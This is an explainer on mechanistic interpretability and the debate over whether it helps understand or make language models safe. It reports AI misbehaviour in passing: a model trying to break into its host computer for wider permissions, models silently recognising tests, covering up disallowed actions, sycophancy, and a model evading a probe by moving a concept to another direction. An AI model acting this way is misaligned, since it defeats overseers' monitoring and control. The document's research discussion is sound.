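# Is mechanistic interpretability an incomplete manual for language models? The debate over its usefulness

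## What mechanistic interpretability does, and why it is compared to an incomplete manual

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the internal parts and computations that cause it. Today it mainly studies language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Researchers record the numbers a trained model computes between prompt and answer, change some of them, and see what happens to the answer. They want to know how these systems work, and many also want to make them safer. Sceptics doubt that the results so far serve either purpose well. One way to express this doubt is to compare the field to an attempt to write a manual for a machine that came without one, with most of the pages still missing.

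### Why there is no manual

Developers design a language model's architecture and training procedure, but they do not choose its parameters, the billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections inside the network and determine what it does. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the parameters start out random. The model predicts the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model writes fluently without anyone having decided how it should do so. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), summarizes this as "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, which develops Claude, told an O'Reilly podcast that nobody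 wrote the logic by hand, as a programmer would.

Anyone who has a copy of a language model can read every parameter and measure every internal value for any prompt, but may still be unable to predict how the model will respond to the next one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the parameters to a compiled computer program, a machine-readable file that an engineer without the source code has to work backwards from. The comparison is close, except that a person wrote the source code of most compiled programs, while a network never had any.

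Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out which computation a language model used to produce its output. For example, given the words "The capital of the country that contains the Louvre is", a competent model continues with "Paris". It might reach that answer in two steps, from the Louvre to France and from France to Paris, or it might produce the same answer from a direct association between the Louvre and Paris, without using the country.

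### Activations, features and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that turns each word or word fragment (a token) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for instance from "Louvre" to the final "is", where the model has to produce its next word. A block called a multilayer perceptron then transforms the list at each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so that, leaving out some rescaling, the list at a given position after layer ℓ is

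h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of everything that the attention heads and perceptrons of layers 1 to ℓ have added,

where h(0) is the list that entered the first layer. The sum matters because it lets researchers ask how much each component contributed. The numbers that the network computes on the way, as opposed to its fixed parameters, are its activations.

A neuron (a single unit of the network, with a single activation) rarely responds to only one concept, such as France, so researchers can't interpret a network simply by matching each neuron to a concept. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. Attention heads are polysemantic too, and *Mechanistic Interpretability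 Needs Philosophy* (2025) treats how to divide a network into meaningful parts as a core open problem of the field.

Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons. A feature is often a direction in the space of possible activations. If φ is the direction for France, then the more strongly the activations h point along φ, the more strongly France is present, and one can write the whole state approximately as a weighted sum of features:

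h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. They count a pattern as a feature of a concept only if it predicts the concept's presence and affects the model's behaviour when researchers strengthen or weaken it. They also treat the sum as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have found representations that no single direction captures.

The leading explanation for why a network mixes concepts in this way is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model stores many more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay overview of the field from 2026, illustrates this with three neurons: the first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Three neurons allow only three pairs, but a thousand allow 499,500. This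 sharing causes interference, because the features' directions can no longer all be at right angles to one another. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A circuit is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. For the Louvre sentence, it might include an attention head that brings information about the museum to the last position and a perceptron that maps a country to its capital. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability over a collection of prompts. Others trace how features interact on one prompt, which gives more information about that prompt but less about the capability in general.

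### Reading activations and changing them

Two of the field's standard tools read a model's activations without changing them. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to detect a particular property. Given many sentences about French and Italian landmarks, a probe might learn to identify the country from the activations alone. Trott, in an explainer on the field's methods, stresses that a successful probe shows what information a classifier can extract from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers also have to decide in advance which property to look for.

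A sparse autoencoder needs no such instruction. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a much longer list, almost all zeros, from which it can reconstruct the original. In terms of the sum above, it looks for a large set of directions φ such that only a few of the weights α are nonzero at any moment. Researchers hope that each direction will match one concept. They have extracted millions of features from single models in this way, though the number of features doesn't measure how good they are.

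To learn what a model uses, researchers have to intervene in it. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero, and shows whether the answer gets worse. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Trott explains it with two prompts close to the running example, one about the Louvre and one about the Colosseum. The measure is log(P(Paris)/P(Rome)), where P is the probability the model gives each word. It should be positive for the Louvre and negative for the Colosseum. Researchers store the activations from the Louvre run, paste them one at a time into the Colosseum run, and note which ones raise the measure. With invented numbers, the measure might be +4 for the Louvre and −4 for the Colosseum, and pasting in one layer's activation at one word might raise it to +3. Dividing 3 by 4 gives 0.75, a sign that this activation carries much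 of what separates the two answers.

Trott ran the same procedure on GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, using sentences in which John or Mary hands over a bottle of milk and the model must predict the recipient's name. Patching was most effective at the name in the early layers and at the final word, "to", in the later layers. The relevant information had moved from the name to the final word as the computation went on.

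Patching from the Louvre to the Colosseum would not settle whether the model goes by way of France, since the pasted activation might carry "Louvre", "France" or "Paris". Testing that requires steering, which changes behaviour by adding or removing a chosen direction as the model runs. If a researcher replaces the France direction with the one for China and gets "Beijing", the model was using the country to reach its answer. If the answer remains "Paris", a direct association between the Louvre and Paris looks more likely, though the swap may have missed something. In a similar experiment described by Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. They found France active inside the model, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they substituted China, Claude gave China's currency. According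 to Anthropic, the model can use the same internal representation of France to recall the country's capital or continent. But Anthropic also found that the set of patterns this representation belongs to plays no role in most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts.

Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which researchers deactivated one part of a model and other parts took over its function, which made the deactivated part look less important than it was. In other cases, there was strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet researchers could change the model's information about that concept by editing a different place.

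### What "mechanistic" means

Whether all of this is mechanistic interpretability depends on whom one asks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of the term:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that discovers causal mechanisms leading from a network's input to its output, at the level of the representations in between.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals.
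- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever comes out of one particular research community, many of whose members arrived from outside the study of language out of concern about the risks of AI.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpreting AI models, and language models above all.

Some of the confusion comes from the term's history. Chris Olah coined it around 2020, when he was working on image classifiers, to distinguish his analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. When he and others turned to language models, an older community had already been probing and analyzing the internals of such models for years, and the term gradually came to cover both groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention a stricter technical definition, not yet widely adopted, that would require a complete causal path from input to output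 and exclude most of the field's early results.

Barez and colleagues take roughly the narrow technical view. For them, a mechanistic analysis must engage with internals and support causal claims through intervention, so a plain probe does not qualify until someone uses the direction it finds to change the model's behaviour. People can therefore disagree about usefulness because they define the field differently. If a company catches a misbehaving model with a linear probe, that is a success for mechanistic interpretability in the broad sense, but a critic using the narrow sense can accept this result and reply that no one discovered a mechanism. Definitions also cause confusion when a defender mistakes criticism of complete reverse engineering for criticism of all study of internals.

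### The comparison with a manual

A machine's manual should list its parts, explain what each part does and how they work together, give a procedure for finding faults, and warn of dangers. A sceptic could argue that mechanistic interpretability has produced only fragments of the parts list and the explanations, with little on faults or dangers, and that these fragments will not serve as a manual. This argument conflates the claim that the manual is incomplete now with the claim that nobody could ever complete it in a form people could read.

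AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes an argument close to the second claim. The weights of an advanced model fill a file measured in terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a reduction by a factor of about a billion were possible, the argument goes, it might suggest that developers could have built a far simpler model in the first place. This is an argument against a short explanation of everything a model does. It is weaker against a long explanation that people consult a page at a time, or a short one that deliberately omits details, such as an account of how a model looks up capitals that doesn't list them.

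On the first claim, the field has done better with some parts of the manual than others. A list of parts exists in a sense, since developers know every layer, head and neuron, but these are the wrong parts for the purpose, for the reasons given above. Sparse autoencoders offer a better list, but different teams mapping the same model have found different features, which is a problem for an inventory.

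There are many descriptions of what a model's parts do, but their quality varies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two things a description can cover: what activates a component, and what its activity does later in the model. Labels based on what activates a component can be too neat. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that seemed to mean "God" but might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no evident connection to religion.

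Researchers have found circuits, which show how a model's parts work together, for a number of narrow tasks. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces a single token. A researcher can graph the computation that produces "Paris", but summarising the computation behind a page on the history of France is much harder because it spans hundreds of tokens.

Mechanistic interpretability provides part of a manual's fault-finding guide, but identifying a fault does not always show how to repair it. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study episodes in which its model Claude Mythos Preview tried to break into the computer it was running on to gain wider permissions. According to Astral Codex Ten, the researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active in those episodes. When they blocked the features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because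 it had been using them to recognise a risk and hold back. The labels may have described the features' subject matter correctly, but the researchers could not tell from them what role the features played.

The field mostly lacks warnings of danger. A manual's warnings are valuable because they cover situations the owner has not yet met. Barez and colleagues consider mechanistic methods most needed for tasks such as proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But finding one pathway to a behaviour does not rule out other pathways, and the researchers acknowledge a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing safety. They regard this gap as an open challenge rather than a fundamental barrier.

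The comparison makes the field look better than it is in one respect. The owner of a printed manual with pages torn out can tell from the page numbers how much is missing, but no one has a similar way to tell how much of a language model is still unexplained.

### Three meanings of "useful"

"Useful", like "mechanistic", is ambiguous in this debate. It can mean that research yields scientific understanding, so that people learn something true about how a model works, whether or not they do anything with it. It can mean that research helps in practice, by making a defined task go better than it would with the simplest existing method. Or it can mean that research guarantees safety, by providing justified assurance that a model will not behave in a certain way even in untested circumstances.

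In the Louvre example, discovering that the model represents France as an intermediate step before answering Paris helps researchers understand the model. If the model named the wrong city and a researcher used that discovery to correct it, the discovery would also be useful in practice, provided that retraining the model or rewording the prompt would not have worked as well or with less effort. Neither the discovery nor the correction would guarantee that the model names the right capital however a user phrases the question.

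Writers on the subject do not always keep these meanings separate. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. By that definition, practical success is already a form of understanding, and prediction on arbitrary inputs comes close to a guarantee. The sceptic who opens the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* complains that current work is far from useful and that it fails to explain much of what models do, and treats the second complaint as a reason to expect the first to persist. That inference may be sound, but it needs separate evidence. A probe can help someone who has no idea how the model works, and someone who has correctly explained a circuit may still be unable to control the behaviour, because the model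 can produce it by another route.

Many studies in the field assume that a better understood model is a safer one, but Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested. A guarantee about a model's behavior is also much easier to disprove than an explanation of it. For example, a model may get from "Louvre" to "Paris" by way of France. That explanation would still be true if the model also had an unexamined route from the museum to the wrong city, but the second route would disprove a guarantee that the model always answers correctly.

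## Arguments from comparison with other complex systems

The manual is one of several comparisons used in debates about how far mechanistic interpretability can go. Sceptics have likened a language model to an elephant, the weather and a human mind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likens the tools he hopes to have to a hospital scanner. The reasoning in each case is that a language model resembles a familiar system, so efforts to understand it should succeed or fail as efforts to understand that system have. Whether this follows depends on whether a language model shares the properties that explain the earlier success or failure.

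### The car and the elephant

In *Cars and Elephants*, the machine learning researcher Krueger (2022) compares two ways to get a safe vehicle. One is to repair a broken-down car by replacing its bad parts. The other is to tinker with a perfectly functioning elephant until its behaviour is safe and predictable. The elephant stands for a neural network, which works although nobody designed its insides, and the tinkering stands for mechanistic interpretability. The car stands for AI that engineers assemble from parts they understand, using modular designs, probabilistic programs and formal methods. Krueger associates this approach with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

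The argument behind the picture needs two definitions. Both concern AGI-level systems, meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a person.

- *Weak tractability* is the claim that people could fully understand such systems, given the right instructions and tools.
- *Strong tractability* is the claim that people can build interpretable systems at that level without sacrificing too much competitiveness, so that the result is not far behind systems nobody understands.

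If strong tractability is true, simple principles must underlie intelligent behaviour, and people must be able to recognise them. Earlier AI research, which relied on explicit symbols and rules, has already supplied some candidates. Krueger sees no reason why extracting these principles from a trained network should be easier than building them in from the start, so he concludes that mechanistic interpretability is probably not the best way to engineer competitive systems. If no such principles exist, he would not expect interpretability to produce safe and competitive systems either.

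Krueger suspects that even weak tractability is false, because a concept such as fairness may have no crisp core to find. He writes that this suspicion may explain more of his scepticism than the elephant comparison does. He spent about an hour on the post and called the argument hand-wavy. He also accepted that interpretability could still provide an extra way to detect danger.

Krueger's two cases leave out a third, in which people could never have designed an advanced system but can understand how it works once someone shows them. Mathematicians are often in this position with other people's proofs. Most replies to him either defend a version of this possibility or deny that interpretability needs full understanding.

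John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, denied that there is a car to repair. In his version, two toddlers are wearing a car costume and making engine noises, and nobody yet knows the mechanics, thermodynamics or chemistry needed to build an engine. People study the elephant to learn those principles. Krueger answered that this would make interpretability harder, since people would have to use its tools to discover new principles. It would also change the field's stated purpose, which was mainly to find out whether a model is doing something bad, such as deceiving people, so that developers could withhold it, build the next one differently or train the deception away.

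Wentworth is sceptical about the car because labelling a symbol does not fix its meaning. A programmer can write a symbolic system with an entry labelled "France", but the label does not make the entry respond to France rather than to, say, French museums. Someone has to connect the symbol to the right structures in a network, and Wentworth thinks they need interpretability to find those structures. Krueger pointed out that engineers can at least impose useful properties such as modularity. Wentworth thought modularity was of limited use if no one knows what the symbols passing between the modules mean. Krueger then suggested that a principled theory of how to train systems, or empirical work, might instead justify confidence in the meanings.

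Developments since then have supported Wentworth. The leading language models of 2026 are still trained networks, and no system built by hand from understood parts matches them. But this does not refute Krueger's argument, which was conditional. If nobody can build a competitive system from understood parts, that is some evidence against strong tractability, and without strong tractability Krueger expects little from interpretability. His opponents need a reason to think that researchers can understand trained networks by taking them apart, even though nobody has managed to design a comparable system from parts they understand.

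The commenter LawrenceC suggested that the space of programs may be easier to search when a large network represents them, so training might find a clean solution that engineers had missed. The commenter also conceded that, as of 2022, nobody had fully reverse-engineered an algorithm from a large network that people could not have written more easily themselves.

Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposed a different definition of strong tractability, in which an advanced system consists of interpretable pieces and researchers can trace any behaviour to a combination of pieces and understand how they produce it together. He thought even this was probably false, though it would be a massive win for safety if true. He added that people who could do this might still be unable to work out which pieces to make and how to assemble them. Krueger replied that one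 can approach any given level of understanding either by extracting pieces from a trained network or by building a system from pieces, and that it is not clear which is harder.

In a short follow-up, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering* (2022), Krueger considered an argument from computer science that might favour extraction. Computers can quickly solve problems in the class P and quickly check proposed solutions to problems in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that checking is sometimes much easier than solving, as it is with a sudoku. Recognising a good mechanism inside a network might likewise be easier than inventing one. Krueger had two doubts about this argument. Researchers would still have to extract a circuit before they could inspect it. The argument also assumes that they could reliably recognise a correct interpretation, which he considered unverifiable.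 Explanations of circuits have no rules as authoritative as those for checking a sudoku solution.

Some commenters compared the two approaches with ordinary software. Koen Holtman, who shares Krueger's doubts, wrote that engineers who want provable safety long ago gave up trying to prove tangled code safe merely because it had passed its tests, and instead design programs so that their safety can be proved. A reader of the follow-up answered that a large, well-documented codebase still has bugs and interactions its programmers never intended, so someone would also have to investigate how an engineered AI system really works. Krueger responded that for a system this complex, the main obstacle to either approach is people's ability to understand the explanation.

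Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected to Krueger's standard, arguing that researchers can get some evidence of whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". He broadly agreed with the post as a criticism of comprehensive reverse engineering. Krueger felt this moved the goalposts, because people in the field constantly talk about mechanistic interpretability and almost never about that narrower aim. He also doubted how much evidence a partial view would give, and thought that telling whether a model is lying probably does require knowing how it chooses between the two words.

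Greenblatt has the stronger argument if the aim is practical help. A thermometer reveals a fever to someone who knows no physiology, and a lie detector could beat chance without a theory of the rest of the model, though experiments would have to show by how much. Krueger's objection is stronger against anyone who infers that a model is honest because the detector found no lies. Scott Emmons made a similar point to LawrenceC, who had suggested that interpretability could place bounds on a model's behaviour. Emmons asked how anyone could know that an unexplained part of the model would stay within those bounds.

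### Weather, minds and the length of an explanation

In a May 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a terabyte of weights could have a paragraph-length explanation, and they also compare language models with other complex systems. A complex system has a huge number of parts with countless weak, nonlinear connections between them, and it has properties that a smaller collection of the same parts lacks. Scientists therefore study such systems through higher-level patterns. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Language models are complex systems too, and their complexity is part of what makes them capable. So Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that research on the models should begin with high-level patterns, and that the search for neurons and circuits should receive fewer resources.

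The comparison with weather supports a weaker conclusion than this. Forecasters can ignore molecules because physicists know which averages to use instead, such as temperature and pressure, and which laws connect them. Researchers have not agreed on equivalent quantities for language models, though features are one proposal. The comparison is an argument against working upward from the smallest parts without such quantities, but not against looking for them.

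Hendrycks and Hiscott propose representation engineering, which involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then amplifying or suppressing them. They report using it to make models more honest and more resistant to attack. This form of steering counts as mechanistic interpretability under the broad technical definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe. The disagreement is therefore partly about which level to start at and whether anyone needs to continue down to circuits.

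Hendrycks and Hiscott compare models with human minds, drawing on Polanyi's paradox, the observation that people know more than they can tell. A driver who takes one parking space rather than the next can seldom say why, because too many subconscious factors contributed. If people cannot explain their own decisions, it seems ambitious to expect a step-by-step account of a model of similar complexity. But the driver cannot explain the choice because introspection reveals so little, and researchers do not have to rely on a model's explanations of itself, since they can record and change its activations. Polanyi's paradox is a good reason to distrust a model's account of its own reasoning, and that distrust is one of the motives for studying its internals.

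The argument about length is stronger. An explanation from which someone could work out every response of a model would amount to a program that does the same thing as the model. It therefore cannot be shorter than the shortest such program, give or take a constant that depends on the language of the explanation. Nobody knows how long that program is, but it can be no longer than the weights plus the small amount of code that runs them. An account of a model's general behaviour might be much shorter because, as Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out, models often keep most of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. But even if an explanation were a thousand times shorter than a terabyte of weights, it would still be a gigabyte long, about as much text as a thousand long novels.

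A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Risks often arise in these cases. They cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who has written that explaining something can lead learners to search for general patterns and overlook the exceptions. This is a serious objection to the idea that a short explanation could make a model safe, but it applies equally to the high-level patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer. A single direction for honesty, for example, also leaves out a lot of detail and may fail in unusual cases.

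Besides making the comparison, they list methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and conclude that the returns have been roughly nonexistent. One kind of saliency map barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values, so it could hardly have reflected what the network had learned. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried another dataset. A months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model found only part of a mechanism. These failures are evidence about particular methods, and saliency maps are not mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense.

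### An MRI for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, a month before Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay, Amodei accepts much of the same description but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He compares developing a model to growing a plant. People provide water, sunlight and a trellis, which determine roughly where the plant grows, but they cannot predict its exact shape. In a footnote, he lists economies, snowflakes and human evolution among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

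He nonetheless believes that researchers can build an "MRI for AI" that is likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would use it as a doctor uses a scanner, to diagnose a problem, treat it, and scan again to see whether the treatment is working. He argues that behavioural tests alone are not enough to detect deception, because they resemble asking a suspected terrorist whether he is a terrorist. He warns developers against training a model directly on the scan's results, because this would destroy the scan's value as an independent check. Astral Codex Ten explains how this can happen with a linear probe. If training penalises a model for storing a concept in one direction of its activations, but the concept still helps with the task, the model may learn to store it in another direction.

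Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that an actual MRI scan supports their side, because it can detect blood flow and show which areas of the brain are associated with a task but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. They are right about scanners, and Amodei wants an instrument more precise than any existing one, able to reveal a model's inner workings fully. The comparison with MRI suits a more modest tool, since a radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the brain produces speech.

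Radiologists have the further advantage of knowing what a tumour looks like on a scan, because doctors have compared many scans with what surgeons and pathologists later found. When Amodei wrote his essay, he knew of no solid evidence that a model had deceived anyone or sought power in truly real-world conditions. Researchers therefore had no confirmed cases against which to calibrate a scan, and had to plant flaws in models. That has begun to change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyber exploits that AI systems directed at real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions.

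Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also gave a nearer goal for Anthropic, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Whether Anthropic has met this goal will be hard to verify, because that requires some idea of how many problems a model has.

Anthropic's later goals were more modest. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), in February 2026 the company aimed, with moderate confidence of success, to use interpretability by 1 October to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" to its assessments of new models. On 19 October it retired the broader goal that included this aim. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, included interpretability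 evidence. But it had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than intended. The roadmap it published that day (Anthropic, 2026) sets no new dated goal for interpretability.

Some newer tools resemble a scan. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pairs two language models. One turns a list of activations into an ordinary-language description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description. The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had apparently recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than truthful description, they checked these findings with other methods.

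In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term agenda of fully understanding models by decomposing them to research likely to help safety work within about 18 months. The team also now studies models at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic has not claimed in any of these documents that interpretability reliably detects most problems. Its new priorities are closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended, though Lindsey's reasons for looking inside models have become more urgent, because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and so are harder to monitor from their outputs.

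### Biologists and their subject

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, considers the claim that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them grow too complex to be useful. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand.

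Part of this description needs qualifying. A network is close to deterministic: the same input gives nearly the same activations each time, which makes experiments easier to repeat. It is less clearly a closed system. Krueger had observed that an advanced system in use will draw on resources outside itself, as people do when they write things down to extend their memory, so researchers would need to understand more than the model. People also did not design the network's mechanisms, which is the point of Amodei's comparison with a plant.

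Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to biology, and they conclude that starting from subatomic particles would be hopeless. This does not contradict Potts, because biologists start from genes, proteins and cells. The biologists' success suggests that people can learn a lot about the parts of a system that no one designed, but this knowledge may not be enough to predict how the whole system behaves. Researchers who know what a drug does to its target protein still have to test the drug on patients, because the rest of the body may respond in unforeseen ways.

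Potts also answers those who regard analysis as a distraction from building better models. Engineers still use models of wind shear, he writes, and AI will need theories too. He cites analysis that has already improved networks. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a new method of attributing a network's decisions. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. But Potts counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability, so a critic who uses the term more narrowly would accept fewer of his examples.

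Potts largely agrees with the sceptics on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial testing. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, for when behavioural tests begin to fail.

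### Parts without a known purpose

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a well-behaved model to a clockwork watch that is ticking normally. Opening the watch can reveal a weakness that will stop it next month. This is the simplest form of the argument for looking inside a model, but it works only if the watchmaker already knows what each wheel does and what a worn one looks like.

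In *Mechanistic interpretability is necessary, but not sufficient, for understanding how LLMs work* (New Savanna, 2023), Bill Benzon argues that without prior knowledge of the whole, examining its parts may not reveal how they fit together or what they are for. He asks how anyone given a catalogued pile of a Gothic cathedral's stone blocks, beams, hinges and coloured glass would work out that the building has flying buttresses. His second example, borrowed from Steven Pinker, is a metal contraption in an antique shop that makes no sense until the shopkeeper explains that it pits olives.

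The comparison to a pile of stones overstates the difficulty, because interpretability researchers have the whole network. They can remove a part, see what fails, and start again with an undamaged copy. They also know what training rewarded the network for and can observe its outputs. But they don't know the purpose of the parts in between, so Benzon sensibly advises studying a model's behavior, such as how it constructs a story, for clues about what to look for inside.

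### How the objects differ

The comparisons so far mix two kinds of difficulty, getting access to a system and making sense of it. A language model differs from the other systems in both respects:

| | Language model | Human brain | Atmosphere | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete record of its state | Yes, for anyone with the weights | No | No | Mostly |
| Exact copies and reruns | Yes | No | Only in simulations | Close copies |
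| Changes to one chosen part | Easy and reversible | Few and coarse | Hardly any | Yes |
| Functions assigned by a designer | Only to general components, such as attention heads | None | None | To nearly every part |

The first column describes access that a neuroscientist would envy, and Amodei invites neuroscientists into the field partly because artificial networks yield data much more easily than biological ones. Researchers with this access can't blame a shortage of data, but they still have to interpret what they collect. When neuroscientists applied their usual methods to a microprocessor that they could record and damage at will, they learned little about how it processes information.

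A car is easier to understand than a language model because its designers decided what its parts are and what counts as a fault. A fuel pump that delivers no fuel is broken because it was designed to deliver fuel. Researchers who study a language model have to propose both the parts and their functions, and a proposal can look right on the examples they happened to try, as with the BERT neuron.

### From possible obstacles to actual ones

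Comparisons with other complex systems can show that complete access to a system's parts does not guarantee understanding of the whole. The smallest parts of the atmosphere obey well-understood laws, for example, yet nobody could forecast rain by following them one at a time. But neither this example nor the biologists' progress can establish whether language models present the same obstacle. That depends on facts about the models, such as how many of their parts do a job that a person can describe.

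In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, treated separately) have one main function. If he is right, neurons in large models are much less tangled than the superposition hypothesis led many researchers to expect, and the sceptics' comparisons are somewhat weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but says that its admirers have exaggerated it, and he quotes an observer who noticed far more excitement outside the field than among interpretability researchers. Even if others confirm the estimate, it describes neurons one at a time, while Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument was about what happens when a very large number of them act together.

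## What a partial explanation can and cannot establish

Nearly all the explanations mechanistic interpretability has produced are partial. Each covers one behaviour, such as naming capitals, on the kinds of input researchers tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, holds that a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. An account of how a model links the Louvre to Paris can therefore be correct while most of the model remains unexplained. Philosophers have asked when such an account counts as understanding, and safety researchers have asked what can be concluded from it about behaviour nobody has examined.

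### Understanding in degrees

Philosophers use the term "objectual understanding" for understanding a subject area, as distinct from understanding why a particular thing happened. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adopts a definition from the philosophers Beisbart and Räz, on which objectual understanding typically requires knowledge of the area and a grasp of connections among the things in it. These connections may be merely logical or probabilistic, so a person can have some objectual understanding without having an explanation. For example, a researcher might know that a model's France direction is active on prompts about the Louvre and usually precedes the answer "Paris", without knowing how the direction leads to that answer. The researcher would still have a small amount of understanding. By this standard, an incomplete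 manual can give its reader some understanding, and the dispute is about how much.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure how complete a mechanistic explanation is. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet have a shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Under one candidate, causal abstraction, a simplified account of a network is correct if intervening on the account has the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this makes correctness all or nothing, although explanations vary in quality and completeness. Applied strictly, the test would reject an account of how a network recalls capital cities if the account were wrong about a single country.

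### From separate explanations to the whole system

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that separate explanations do not add up to an understanding of the system. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, choosing a method to suit each question. One method highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a decision, and another shows what people would have had to change to get a different one. Each answer may be right, but together they don't describe how the system's parts produce its behaviour, so they are a poor guide to what it will do with unfamiliar input.

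Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When people stuck a label that read "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the parts of the image that influenced the classification would show that the label mattered, but not why. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written words, which explains the mistake and suggests that other labels would have the same effect. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the weakness. But anyone who thought of labelling an apple could have found it, and the main benefit of knowing about the neurons may be that it gives people the idea to try such tests.

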